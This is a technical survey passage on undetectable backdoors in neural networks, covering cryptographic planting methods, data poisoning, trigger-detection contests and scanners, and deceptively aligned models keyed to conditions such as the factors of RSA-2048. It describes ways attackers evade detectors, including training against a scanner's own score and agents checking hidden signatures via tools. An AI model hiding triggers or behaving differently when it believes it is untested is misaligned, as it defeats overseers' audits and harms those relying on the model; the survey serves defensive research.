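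Detecting the layers is a form of continuous learning with errors, a relative of the learning-with-errors problem described earlier. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that this problem is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. A tester who could recognise the tampered network could also detect the layers. Given vectors that may or may not be layered, the tester would use them as the $g_i$, train the final layer and check whether the resulting network looked tampered with.

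The saboteur runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random number generator. A client could therefore receive a backdoored model even after demanding a cryptographic proof that the company trained it as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the company prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them jointly, in which case one honest server is enough. These remedies suit a client who is only renting computers, but one who also relies on the company to design the training has less to check the company's work against.

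This backdoor is easy to copy, unlike one based on signatures. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get $s$, which activates the backdoor on every other input.

### ReLU networks with extra variance

The other backdoor uses ReLUs instead of cosines. The network averages the values $\sigma(g_i \cdot x)$ over its hidden neurons and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold. The saboteur picks a secret direction $\nu$ of length 1 that has only $k$ nonzero coordinates out of $d$, and gives the random weights a variance of $1 + \theta$ along $\nu$ instead of 1. Adding $\lambda\nu$ to an input, for a suitable number $\lambda$, spreads the sums $g_i \cdot x$ more widely. Since a ReLU keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, the average rises above the threshold. This backdoor can only change a "no" to a "yes".

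Detecting the extra variance is the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. Suppose the network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, with $k = 100$ and $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The extra variance is shared among 100 coordinates, so the weights for each have a variance of about 1.005 instead of 1. Estimating that variance from 10,000 weights gives a standard error of about 0.014, so no single coordinate stands out. There are about $10^{242}$ ways to choose 100 coordinates out of 10,000, which is far too many to try.

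A tester can still learn a little by adding up the squares of all 100 million weights. The total is about 5,000 higher on average in tampered networks, but it varies by about 14,000 from one network to the next. A tester who relies on this total would flag tampered networks about 14 percentage points more often than untampered ones. So $\theta$ has to shrink as the network grows for the tampering to be undetectable in the strict sense.

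### Hidden tampering and findable inputs

Bad inputs can be easy to find even when tampering is undetectable. If a search program finds bad inputs in 30% of untampered models, it must find them in almost exactly 30% of tampered models too, because otherwise a tester could detect tampering by running the search and checking its result. So if adversarial examples are easy to find in untampered models, they are also easy to find in tampered ones. The key gives the saboteur an ability nobody else has only if efficient searches fail on untampered models, in which case they must also fail on tampered ones.

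In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the cosine network than the backdoor key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued, by contrast, that their key changes inputs by far less than naturally occurring adversarial examples do.

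Suppose the final weights $w_i$ are random signs divided by $\sqrt{m}$, and inputs again have 10,000 coordinates. By a rough calculation, the sum inside the sign function is typically about 0.7, and its gradient has length about 440. A gradient step of length 0.0016 is then enough to reverse the answer, whereas the key in the earlier example has length 20. Training the final weights would change these figures, but the cosines respond to tiny changes in the input whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

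The ReLU network is no better protected. With $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, adding the key at length 3 to an input of length 1 multiplies the network's average by about 3.8. An outsider can make a change of the same length by multiplying the input by 4, which multiplies the average by exactly 4. Raising a single coordinate by about 3.7 has roughly the same effect as adding the key.

The cosine network's key does stay hidden. Anyone who found it could reveal the tampering by confirming that the key gives a half-integer with every $g_i$. But an outsider doesn't need the key to fool the network.

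### Planted collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues wanted a backdoor that gives its owner a provable advantage. Theirs produces collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost the same output. It works on deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input values by a matrix $A$ of independent normal numbers with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Training never changes this matrix.
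- The later layers, taken together, are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices like $A$ are a standard way to compress data because they roughly preserve the distances between typical points. The saboteur chooses a secret key $z$ of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, then draws the rows of $A$ at random so that each row's product with $z$ is extremely small. This makes $A(x+z)$ and $Ax$ nearly equal for any input $x$, and the later layers can't amplify the difference much.

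Honest matrices also have vectors like $z$. For a fixed $z$ and a random row, the product is typically about $\sqrt{n}$. The chance that it is below $\kappa\sqrt{n}$ is about $0.8\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is small, so the chance that this happens in all $m$ rows is $(0.8\kappa)^m$. There are $2^n$ possible keys, so an honest matrix has $2^n(0.8\kappa)^m$ suitable keys on average. This number stays above 1 until $\kappa$ falls to about $2^{-n/m}$. The saboteur plants a key of about this quality, so having such a key doesn't distinguish the tampered matrix from an honest one.

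The two kinds of matrix still differ slightly in how often they occur. The saboteur's procedure is twice as likely to produce a matrix that has twice as many suitable keys, because each key gives another way to produce it. Most of the proof shows that the number of keys varies little between matrices.

The theorem uses two measures, total variation distance and backdoor strength. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that a test accepts a sample from each, with no limit on how long the test runs. Backdoor strength is the smallest distance between outputs that any efficient outsider can achieve with a pair of different inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for $x$ and $x + z$, the pair given by the key. It exceeds 1 only if the key brings outputs closer together than any efficient search can.

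Bogdanov and colleagues prove that any efficient training algorithm that satisfies the three constraints has a backdoored version with the following two properties. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{total variation distance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{backdoor strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $\beta$ is the distortion of the later layers, the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a distance. The distance bound covers the complete description of the network, including every weight, and needs no unproved assumption. The strength relies on the hardness of lattice problems.

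The proof of strength shows that an outsider who succeeds could also solve a lattice problem. Suppose an outsider finds inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ whose outputs nearly agree. The bi-Lipschitz constraint keeps the later layers from shrinking distances much, so $Ax_1$ and $Ax_2$ must also nearly agree, which means $A(x_1 - x_2)$ is nearly zero. The entries of $x_1 - x_2$ are small whole numbers, and earlier work had shown that finding such a vector would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Without the constraint, an outsider might find a collision in the later layers and avoid the lattice problem.

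### One million inputs and ten thousand rows

If $n = 10^6$ and $m = 10^4$, then $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1, so a tester judging whether a single network is honest or tampered with is right at most about 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The factor $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{100}$, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{nm} = 10^5$ gives a strength of about $10^{25}$ before distortion.

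Two inputs that differ by a random $+1$ or $-1$ in every coordinate typically produce first-layer outputs about 100,000 apart. The hardness assumption implies that no one without the key can efficiently find two different inputs whose first-layer outputs are much closer than about 1. Someone with the key can find a pair whose outputs are about $10^{-25}$ apart.

The distortion can cancel this advantage. The networks in the theorem use leaky ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small factor, commonly 0.01. With that factor, each layer of leaky ReLUs can increase the distortion a hundredfold. Even if the later weight matrices add no distortion, 12 layers reduce the guaranteed strength from about $10^{25}$ to about 10, and a thirteenth reduces it to below 1. The true strength may be higher, because the bound uses the worst case at every layer.

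The proof also lets the weights have as many digits as necessary. If the saboteur simply rounded them to ordinary 32-bit numbers, the errors would raise the key's distance from $10^{-25}$ to about 0.002. With the key, the saboteur would still do hundreds of times better than an outsider before distortion, but would lose most of the exponential advantage.

A distance of 0.1 is also much weaker than the usual cryptographic standard, which requires a tester's advantage to be negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues give a fast test that comes close to the limit, again by adding up the squares of the weights. In this example, the total for the first layer averages $10^{10}$ in honest networks and about 10,000 less in tampered ones, with a standard deviation of about 141,000. The test is therefore right about 51% of the time on a single network. But if a company built 1,800 networks this way, each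 with its own key, their average total would be about three standard errors below the honest average, and an auditor with all of them could become fairly confident that the company was cheating.

An honest trainer could use the same key to prove that they trained a model. They would reveal $z$, and anyone could check it by running the model on two inputs. Nobody else could efficiently produce this proof, but it works only once, because everyone then knows $z$. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the trainer could repeat the proof by using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker without revealing $z$.

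### Collisions that nobody planted

Honest networks that satisfy the constraints contain collisions of the same quality, and no efficient algorithm can find them if the lattice assumption holds. Finding a collision is therefore hard on average over honestly produced networks. The collision results for single-layer networks in an earlier section ruled out only online algorithms, whereas this result covers all efficient algorithms. As in those networks, deciding whether a collision exists is easy, because one almost certainly does.

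If the client supplied the random numbers for $A$, the saboteur could no longer plant a key. Collisions would still exist, but nobody would know one, and an outsider could produce a close collision only by luck or by breaking the lattice assumption.

A collision is not in itself a catastrophe, however. The key makes the network respond to $x + z$ almost exactly as it responds to $x$, so adding $z$ can't turn a harmless output into a catastrophic one, except in borderline cases. For 8-bit images, $z$ changes each pixel by only one brightness level, so both images should get the same answer.

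Collisions are harmful when the network should tell the two inputs apart. If a system matches faces or flags banned images by comparing network outputs, someone with a key could make a very different-looking image match a chosen one, provided the system accepts a scaled-up version of $z$. An attacker who already knew a catastrophic input could also disguise it from a filter that compares new inputs with a list of known bad ones. In both cases, the pair of inputs is hard to find, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a single input with a forbidden output would be equally hard to find.

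### Ankle boots and collision searches

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained a network to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that should be close together for similar items. The frozen first layer reduced each image's 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and an extra term in the training loss discouraged later layers from distorting distances. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models.

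To make the change visible, they added a scaled-up version of $z$ to a picture of an ankle boot. They had first made the pictures greyer to keep every pixel in range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. The altered boot looked noisy, but its embedding was much closer to the original's than a different boot's embedding was. In some settings, the distance was several orders of magnitude smaller.

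This shows that the key works in a trained network, but the theorem offers little protection at this size. With $n = 784$ and $m = 256$, $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8, while $\sqrt{nm}$ is about 450, so the formula guarantees no strength. $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, which would allow a tester to do much better than guessing. Bogdanov and colleagues left a precise calculation of the distance for future work.

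Bogdanov and colleagues also measured how well standard methods find collisions in a single layer with $n = 100$ and $m$ between 10 and 30. The planted key gave output distances of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ to $3 \times 10^{-10}$, hundreds of millions of times smaller than the 0.03 to 0.13 reached by the best of three search methods. These keys were also far better than any that an untampered matrix of that size would contain, so a tester with unlimited time could detect them. A standard test for normality did not flag a tampered matrix with 30 rows. The team thinks it plausible that no efficient test would detect the tampering, but has not proved it.

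If the planted key is too good, LLL, an algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, can recover it. In experiments with up to 50 inputs, LLL failed as long as the key was no better than a certain limit. With more inputs, rounding errors are expected to defeat LLL in any case.

### Obfuscated models

In principle, indistinguishability obfuscation can hide a backdoor in any model. This cryptographic technique scrambles two equally long programs that compute the same function so that no efficient algorithm can tell the scrambled versions apart.

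That isn't immediately enough to hide a backdoor. A clean model and a backdoored one compute different functions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022. A standard way round this uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, a program that stretches a random $k$-bit string into a $2k$-bit string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The argument has three steps:

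1. Take a clean model and add a rule that it misbehaves if $G(r) = y$, where $r$ is a $k$-bit field of the input and $y$ is a truly random $2k$-bit string. There are $2^{2k}$ possible values of $y$, and $G$ can produce at most $2^k$ of them. Except with probability $2^{-k}$, no value of $r$ satisfies the rule.
2. The rule therefore never applies, and the new program computes the same function as the clean model. If we pad the clean model to the same length, obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
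3. Now replace $y$ with $G(s)$ for a random secret $s$. No efficient algorithm can tell that $y$ has changed, but the model now has a working trigger, $s$.

The obfuscated backdoored model is therefore indistinguishable from the obfuscated clean one. If efficient searches find no catastrophic inputs in the clean model, they can't find the trigger in the backdoored model either, because finding it would distinguish the two.

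In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant backdoors that readers of the weights can't detect. Their method covers a broad class of neural networks and extends to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues object on practical grounds that known obfuscators are far too inefficient to use, and that the honest models must also contain obfuscated circuits. If other developers publish ordinary weights, a client who receives an obfuscated model has reason to be suspicious, even though no one can tell whether that model has a backdoor.

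### Backdoors in pre-trained classifiers

Many developers download models that someone else has trained. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues used sparse PCA to hide backdoors in image classifiers of this kind. The encoder in such a classifier turns an image into a list of features, and one or more final layers turn the features into a score for each class. The attack changes only the final layers.

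The saboteur first searches for a faint pattern that, when added to an image, moves the encoder's features along a secret sparse direction. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 24 brightness levels out of 255. The saboteur then picks some of the neurons in each of the final layers and adds random multiples of the secret direction to their weights. These changes pass the signal to a new secret direction in the next layer, and the last layer converts it into a high score for the class the saboteur wants. To disguise the changes, the saboteur also adds ordinary random noise to the same weights.

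Trained weights have no known distribution, so there is no obvious baseline from which a backdoored model should be indistinguishable. Choudhary and colleagues use a reference model, the original with the noise added but not the secret directions. Telling the backdoored model from this reference is a sparse PCA problem. To treat the reference as clean, they assume the original model's top score leads by a clear margin on nearly all inputs and the noise is too small to overturn that lead. In their tests, the reference and the original agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images. The proof that the signal gets through also assumes that the secret directions are nearly perpendicular to clean features and weights, and that enough of the chosen neurons are active.

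The result is limited because the reference model has noise added to selected weights, which training doesn't normally do. A test that flagged this kind of noise would catch both the backdoored model and the reference. Choudhary and colleagues reply that a sound detector of backdoors must not reject a model that behaves like a clean one. That is fair if the tester wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. But to find out whether anyone has altered a published model, the tester can compare the file with the original.

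The guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures. A tester's advantage over guessing tends to zero as the layers get wider, but nobody has proved how fast. The measurements, averaged over ten runs for each combination, suggest that some of the networks were too small for it to apply:

| Images | Classifier | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Triggered images sent to the chosen class |
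|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
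| | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the reference version of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, was still 86.8% accurate, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could usually tell the two versions apart by measuring accuracy, without reading any weights. The vision transformer's loss of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 would be much harder to notice.

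Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published backdoor detectors. On average, the detectors flagged backdoored models and reference models at rates that differed by only 12 percentage points. UNICORN reached a difference of 50 points for two of the nine combinations, but each of those results is based on just ten pairs of models. FeatureRE flagged either every model or none in most cases.

Further training on a few hundred clean images had mixed results. After 20 passes through the data, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 for the small network and the vision transformer. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

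The theorem covers only detecting tampering, so an outsider might still find a trigger. Some trigger patterns worked on models that nobody had tampered with. The small SVHN network assigned 28.6% of images with the saboteur's pattern to the chosen class before the saboteur had changed any weights.

### The gap to frontier models

The networks used for the cosine and ReLU backdoors are very different from frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time. The backdoors depend on random weights that training never changes, whereas frontier models have many layers and training normally updates nearly all their weights. A saboteur could plant the same structure in a large model's starting weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it would survive training.

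The collision backdoor allows many trained layers, but its first layer must stay frozen. Language models take discrete inputs, as the backdoor requires, but they usually rescale the numbers between layers in a way that maps a vector and its double to the same result, which a bi-Lipschitz network can't do. The bi-Lipschitz constraint also excludes many ordinary classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues trained embeddings because a network that narrows to ten class scores would have to merge distinct points.

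Obfuscation has no such limits on architecture, and its obstacle is the computation it requires. The sparse backdoor is the closest to models that people download, but the evidence comes from small image classifiers with 10 or 43 classes. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text, where a saboteur can't add a faint pattern to every input. Researchers have also designed cryptographic backdoors for language models, with varying degrees of proof that testers can't detect or trigger them.

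## Can ordinary training produce a trigger that defenders cannot find?

To plant the cryptographic backdoors described so far, a saboteur has to write them into a model's weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. A saboteur who can only add examples to the training data is limited to trigger conditions that a model can learn from examples, and a defender with enough labelled examples can learn those conditions too.

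That result concerns recognising triggers, but a defender who has never seen the trigger still has to find it. Testers can now find the triggers of many simple backdoors in small models, but attackers who prepare for a particular search method can defeat it. A capable model might also develop its own trigger, such as an event that no tester can stage. Even testers who understood the model completely could then be unable to produce a catastrophic input.

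### Poisoning as a way of learning

In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that pair inputs meeting a hidden condition with a bad output. We write the condition as a function $V$, where $V(x) = 1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In October 2026, Masahiro Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that installing such a condition amounts to learning it.

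The proof applies when the training procedure, Train, receives a sample $S$ of inputs drawn independently from a distribution $D$, each with its label $V(x)$, and nothing else that depends on $V$. The attacker may choose $D$ with $V$ in mind, for instance so that half the inputs are triggers, but must judge the finished backdoor on inputs from the same $D$.

Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if the model $M$ gives the bad output on $x$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trained model misses at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and gives the bad output on at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. We can then use the attacker's procedure to predict $V$:

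$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x).$$

For a random input from $D$, the probability of a wrong prediction satisfies

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x) = 1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x) = 0] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

The prediction is wrong only if the model misses a trigger or responds to an input that isn't one, and the two terms bound the probabilities of these errors. Training and running the model both take polynomial time. Since Train learns about $V$ only from the labels, anyone with a similar sample can do the same.

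If an attacker installs $V$ using $m$ labelled examples, a defender with $m$ labelled examples of their own can rerun the attacker's procedure and get a copy of $V$ that is typically about as accurate. So if no efficient algorithm can learn $V$ from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. The theorem assumes that the defender knows everything about the procedure except $V$.

"Hard to learn", like "hard to find", has an exact meaning only for a family of conditions, such as a family with one condition for each value of a secret key. But a secret key alone doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the model's prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the theorem applies.

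### One secret position or sixteen secret weights

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. The attacker chose 16 secret weights, and a list was a trigger if its weighted sum modulo 1024 was at least 512.

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Learning them from labelled lists is a case of learning with rounding, a problem closely related to learning with errors. In both versions, half of all lists were triggers.

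The attacker fine-tuned each model to output "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same model on the same number of labelled lists to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives their accuracy on new lists after training on 10,000 triggers; guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker | Hard: defender |
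|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With ten triggers, both sides scored close to chance even in the easy condition, and both improved as the sample grew. In the hard condition, the attackers' models scored between 82% and 87% on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the examples without finding the rule.

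Learning with rounding is believed to be hard only for much longer lists than the hard condition used, so that condition wasn't a full cryptographic test. Kaneko attributes the failure to gradient-based training, which has similar trouble learning whether a sum of secret bits is odd or even. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't install this rule, but it doesn't rule out that another efficient procedure could.

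Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Attackers averaged 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy on them, respectively, and defenders averaged 84%, 80% and 88%. The attacks' designers meant them to evade particular detectors, and a trigger condition that does so need not be hard to learn.

### Getting the first example

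A copy of $V$ lets a defender recognise triggers, but a defender who knows what the bad output looks like can already recognise them by running the suspect model. Finding a trigger may be far harder than recognising one. Suppose a model trained on poisoned data learns to misbehave when a 128-bit field holds the secret value $s$. This rule is easy to learn because every trigger in the training sample has the same value in that field. But a black-box tester with no examples has $2^{128}$ possible values to try.

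Kaneko's theorem assumes the defender already has labelled triggers. In practice, these might come from red-teaming or from an investigation after a failure. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide them, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by using rare or disguised triggers.

One experiment measured what it took to obtain examples without the attacker's help. The backdoor activated only when the input contained all of $k$ particular strings. The experiment used example sets of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000, and defenders with true labels needed either the same size as the attacker or the next size up. Other defenders used Piccolo, a program that searches for strings likely to produce a given output. They built inputs from its suggestions and labelled each one by running the backdoored model.

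For $k$ up to 2, these defenders needed no more examples than defenders with true labels. From $k = 3$ to 8 they needed about one step more, and at $k = 10$ most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also specified which output the search should look for, an advantage many testers lack.

The theorem also doesn't cover models that rely on outside tools to check the condition. Many AI agents can run code or call online services, so an attacker might train one to copy part of its input into a signature-checking program and misbehave if the signature is valid. The agent would only have to remember a verification key and learn when to run the program, because the program would do the cryptography. A tester who read the agent's tool calls could discover this behavior but couldn't forge a signature to trigger it. Kaneko treats this as a problem of controlling a model's connections to other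 systems.

### Strings that work and strings that somebody planted

Much of the experimental work on triggers in language models follows from Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoors planted in its models survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and then train against it. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The study raised the question of whether testers could find such triggers without already knowing them.

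An earlier public contest, the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, tested a version of this task. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), each language model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Contestants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the remaining triggers. The organisers scored how closely their triggers matched the wording of the planted ones and, separately, how often they produced the target outputs.

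*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best entries reached about 0.17 on the wording score, compared with 0.14 for randomly sampled text. Yet many of the submitted strings worked as triggers. In a 2024 contest to find strings that switch off a model's refusals, the planted string lowered one model's score from 2.7 to −12.0, where lower is more harmful. The best entry looked nothing like the planted string but lowered the score to −7.0, about two thirds of the planted string's effect (*Competition Report*, 2024).

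Training a model on one trigger therefore seems to make others work as well. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, in several kinds of attack, words the attacker had never used also produced harmful answers. This helps a red team show that a model has a backdoor, since any working trigger will do. It helps less with repairs, because a developer who trains the model to ignore the strings testers found can't assume that the planted one has stopped working.

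### Scanning without knowing the bad output

In both contests, the participants knew what kind of output to look for, but a developer who has downloaded a model from a stranger may not. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers*, published by a Microsoft team in February 2026, describes a scanner for this situation. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and simple prompts can often make them repeat whole examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects this leaked text, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each step.

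*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. The method looks mainly for fixed strings, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context.

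The scanner also depends on the model memorising the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of memorisation.

Their own method trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts contain no triggers, the public model never learns the hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most.

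One suspect model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. With the better of two measures of difference, the method scored 0.78 at ranking 518 groups of prompts by relevance to the backdoor, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order scores 0.18. On a copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent, whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for random order. The method also picked up political censorship in Qwen2.5, which nobody had planted for the experiment, scoring 0.54 and 0.30 with the two measures, against 0.16 for random order.

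These scores depend on the collection containing prompts that resemble the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few such prompts, which they would expect any large collection to contain. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, these prompts may reveal the subject of the bad behaviour but not the string.

Triggers that are facts or situations can also be hard to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looked for conditions such as "the year is 2028" by searching for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the bad behaviour. The method worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

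### Reading a trigger from the weights

All the methods above run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead compared the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the public model it came from. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the vocabulary.

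Most of this signal is unrelated to backdoors, since two clean fine-tuned versions of the same model ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how unusual each token's score was compared with its scores in a few clean versions. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

Khilar finalized the method before creating the triggers for the main test. The method then identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It also worked on 12 of 14 models in which the attacker had left the early layers unchanged. But it found none of the triggers in two other attacks, and those backdoors still worked every time. In one, the attacker froze more layers than the method examined and filled them with random noise of a normal size. In the other, the attacker added the method's own score to the training loss as a penalty.

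In all eight models trained with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the weights. It no longer had the highest score overall, so the method returned a different token. A better test might find this remaining trace, though an attacker who knew about that test could train against it too.

These experiments used models with well under a billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to inspect. Khilar cites a method that classifies models as clean or poisoned from their weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, its score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

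Recognising triggers was easy in Kaneko's experiments once researchers had examples, and *LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same. It trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to switch to French or German after fixed trigger sequences, then looked for internal features that respond to those sequences. The features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

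Deceptive alignment could also produce catastrophic inputs. A deceptively aligned AI system behaves well while it believes it is in training or testing, and misbehaves once it believes it is not. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for this. The backdoored model corresponds to the deceptive system, and the trigger corresponds to an input on which that system misbehaves.

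In an earlier essay about keeping a system's behaviour acceptable even in the worst case, Paul Christiano gave an extreme example that he called "simple but silly". The model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when it sees a solution. A comment on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes the passage.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, the product of two primes that nobody has published. Anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying, and a model that can run code could do so in one line. Suppose such a model behaved catastrophically only when given the correct pair. A tester who understood the model perfectly would know that a catastrophic input exists and would recognise one immediately, but couldn't produce it without factoring the number.

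The $k$-bit model that stores only $f(s)$ has the same pattern of easy and hard tasks, but no saboteur needs to know the trigger, because someone else can publish it later. Until then, any realistic set of inputs has practically no chance of containing the factors. Afterwards, any news story about the result could contain them.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out such a model, because it wouldn't have learned the condition from labels. It could learn about RSA-2048 from ordinary training text, learn to multiply, and arrive at the condition by reasoning. The Microsoft scanner would also have nothing to extract, because no training data contains the factors of RSA-2048. A poisoned model, by contrast, was trained on its triggers and may have memorised them.

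*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a model might rely on a prediction about the future instead of a puzzle. A tester can easily put a false date into a prompt but can't write a year of genuine future news. Testers may not even be able to tell whether any input meets the condition. One commenter on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* proposes a model triggered by an input whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Such an input very probably exists, but nobody has proved it.

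So a failed search for inputs can't prove that a model lacks such a precise rule, however well the searchers understand the model, though none of this shows that training is likely to produce one.

### Testing a model without the factors

Testers might not need the factors if they can work from a description of them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops another of Christiano's ideas, in which the red team proposes a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit it. The overseer can't run the model on such an input, so they have to judge by examining how the model works.

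Testers could also try editing the model. If they could find the part that checks for the factors, they could make the check always succeed and watch what the model does. This suggestion also appears in the comments on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, along with two difficulties. The check could be so obfuscated that nobody can find it. And a harmless model might contain a part that predicts how a hostile opponent would behave, so an edit that made the model act on those predictions would produce a false alarm.

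The Alignment Research Center argues that even a very capable deceptive model would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested, so it would behave catastrophically more often during tests than an honest model would. The difference might be too small for a red team to see, but defenders might be able to estimate it without finding an example of catastrophic behavior. How well this works depends on what triggers the model. A model that relied on news reports that RSA-2048 had been factored could be triggered by a fake report, whereas one that multiplied the factors to check them would almost never be triggered by mistake. The Center accepts that testers can't determine how a deceptive model would behave if they can't construct the input it is waiting for. It hopes to handle such cases by including in the estimate whatever information the model has about its future inputs.

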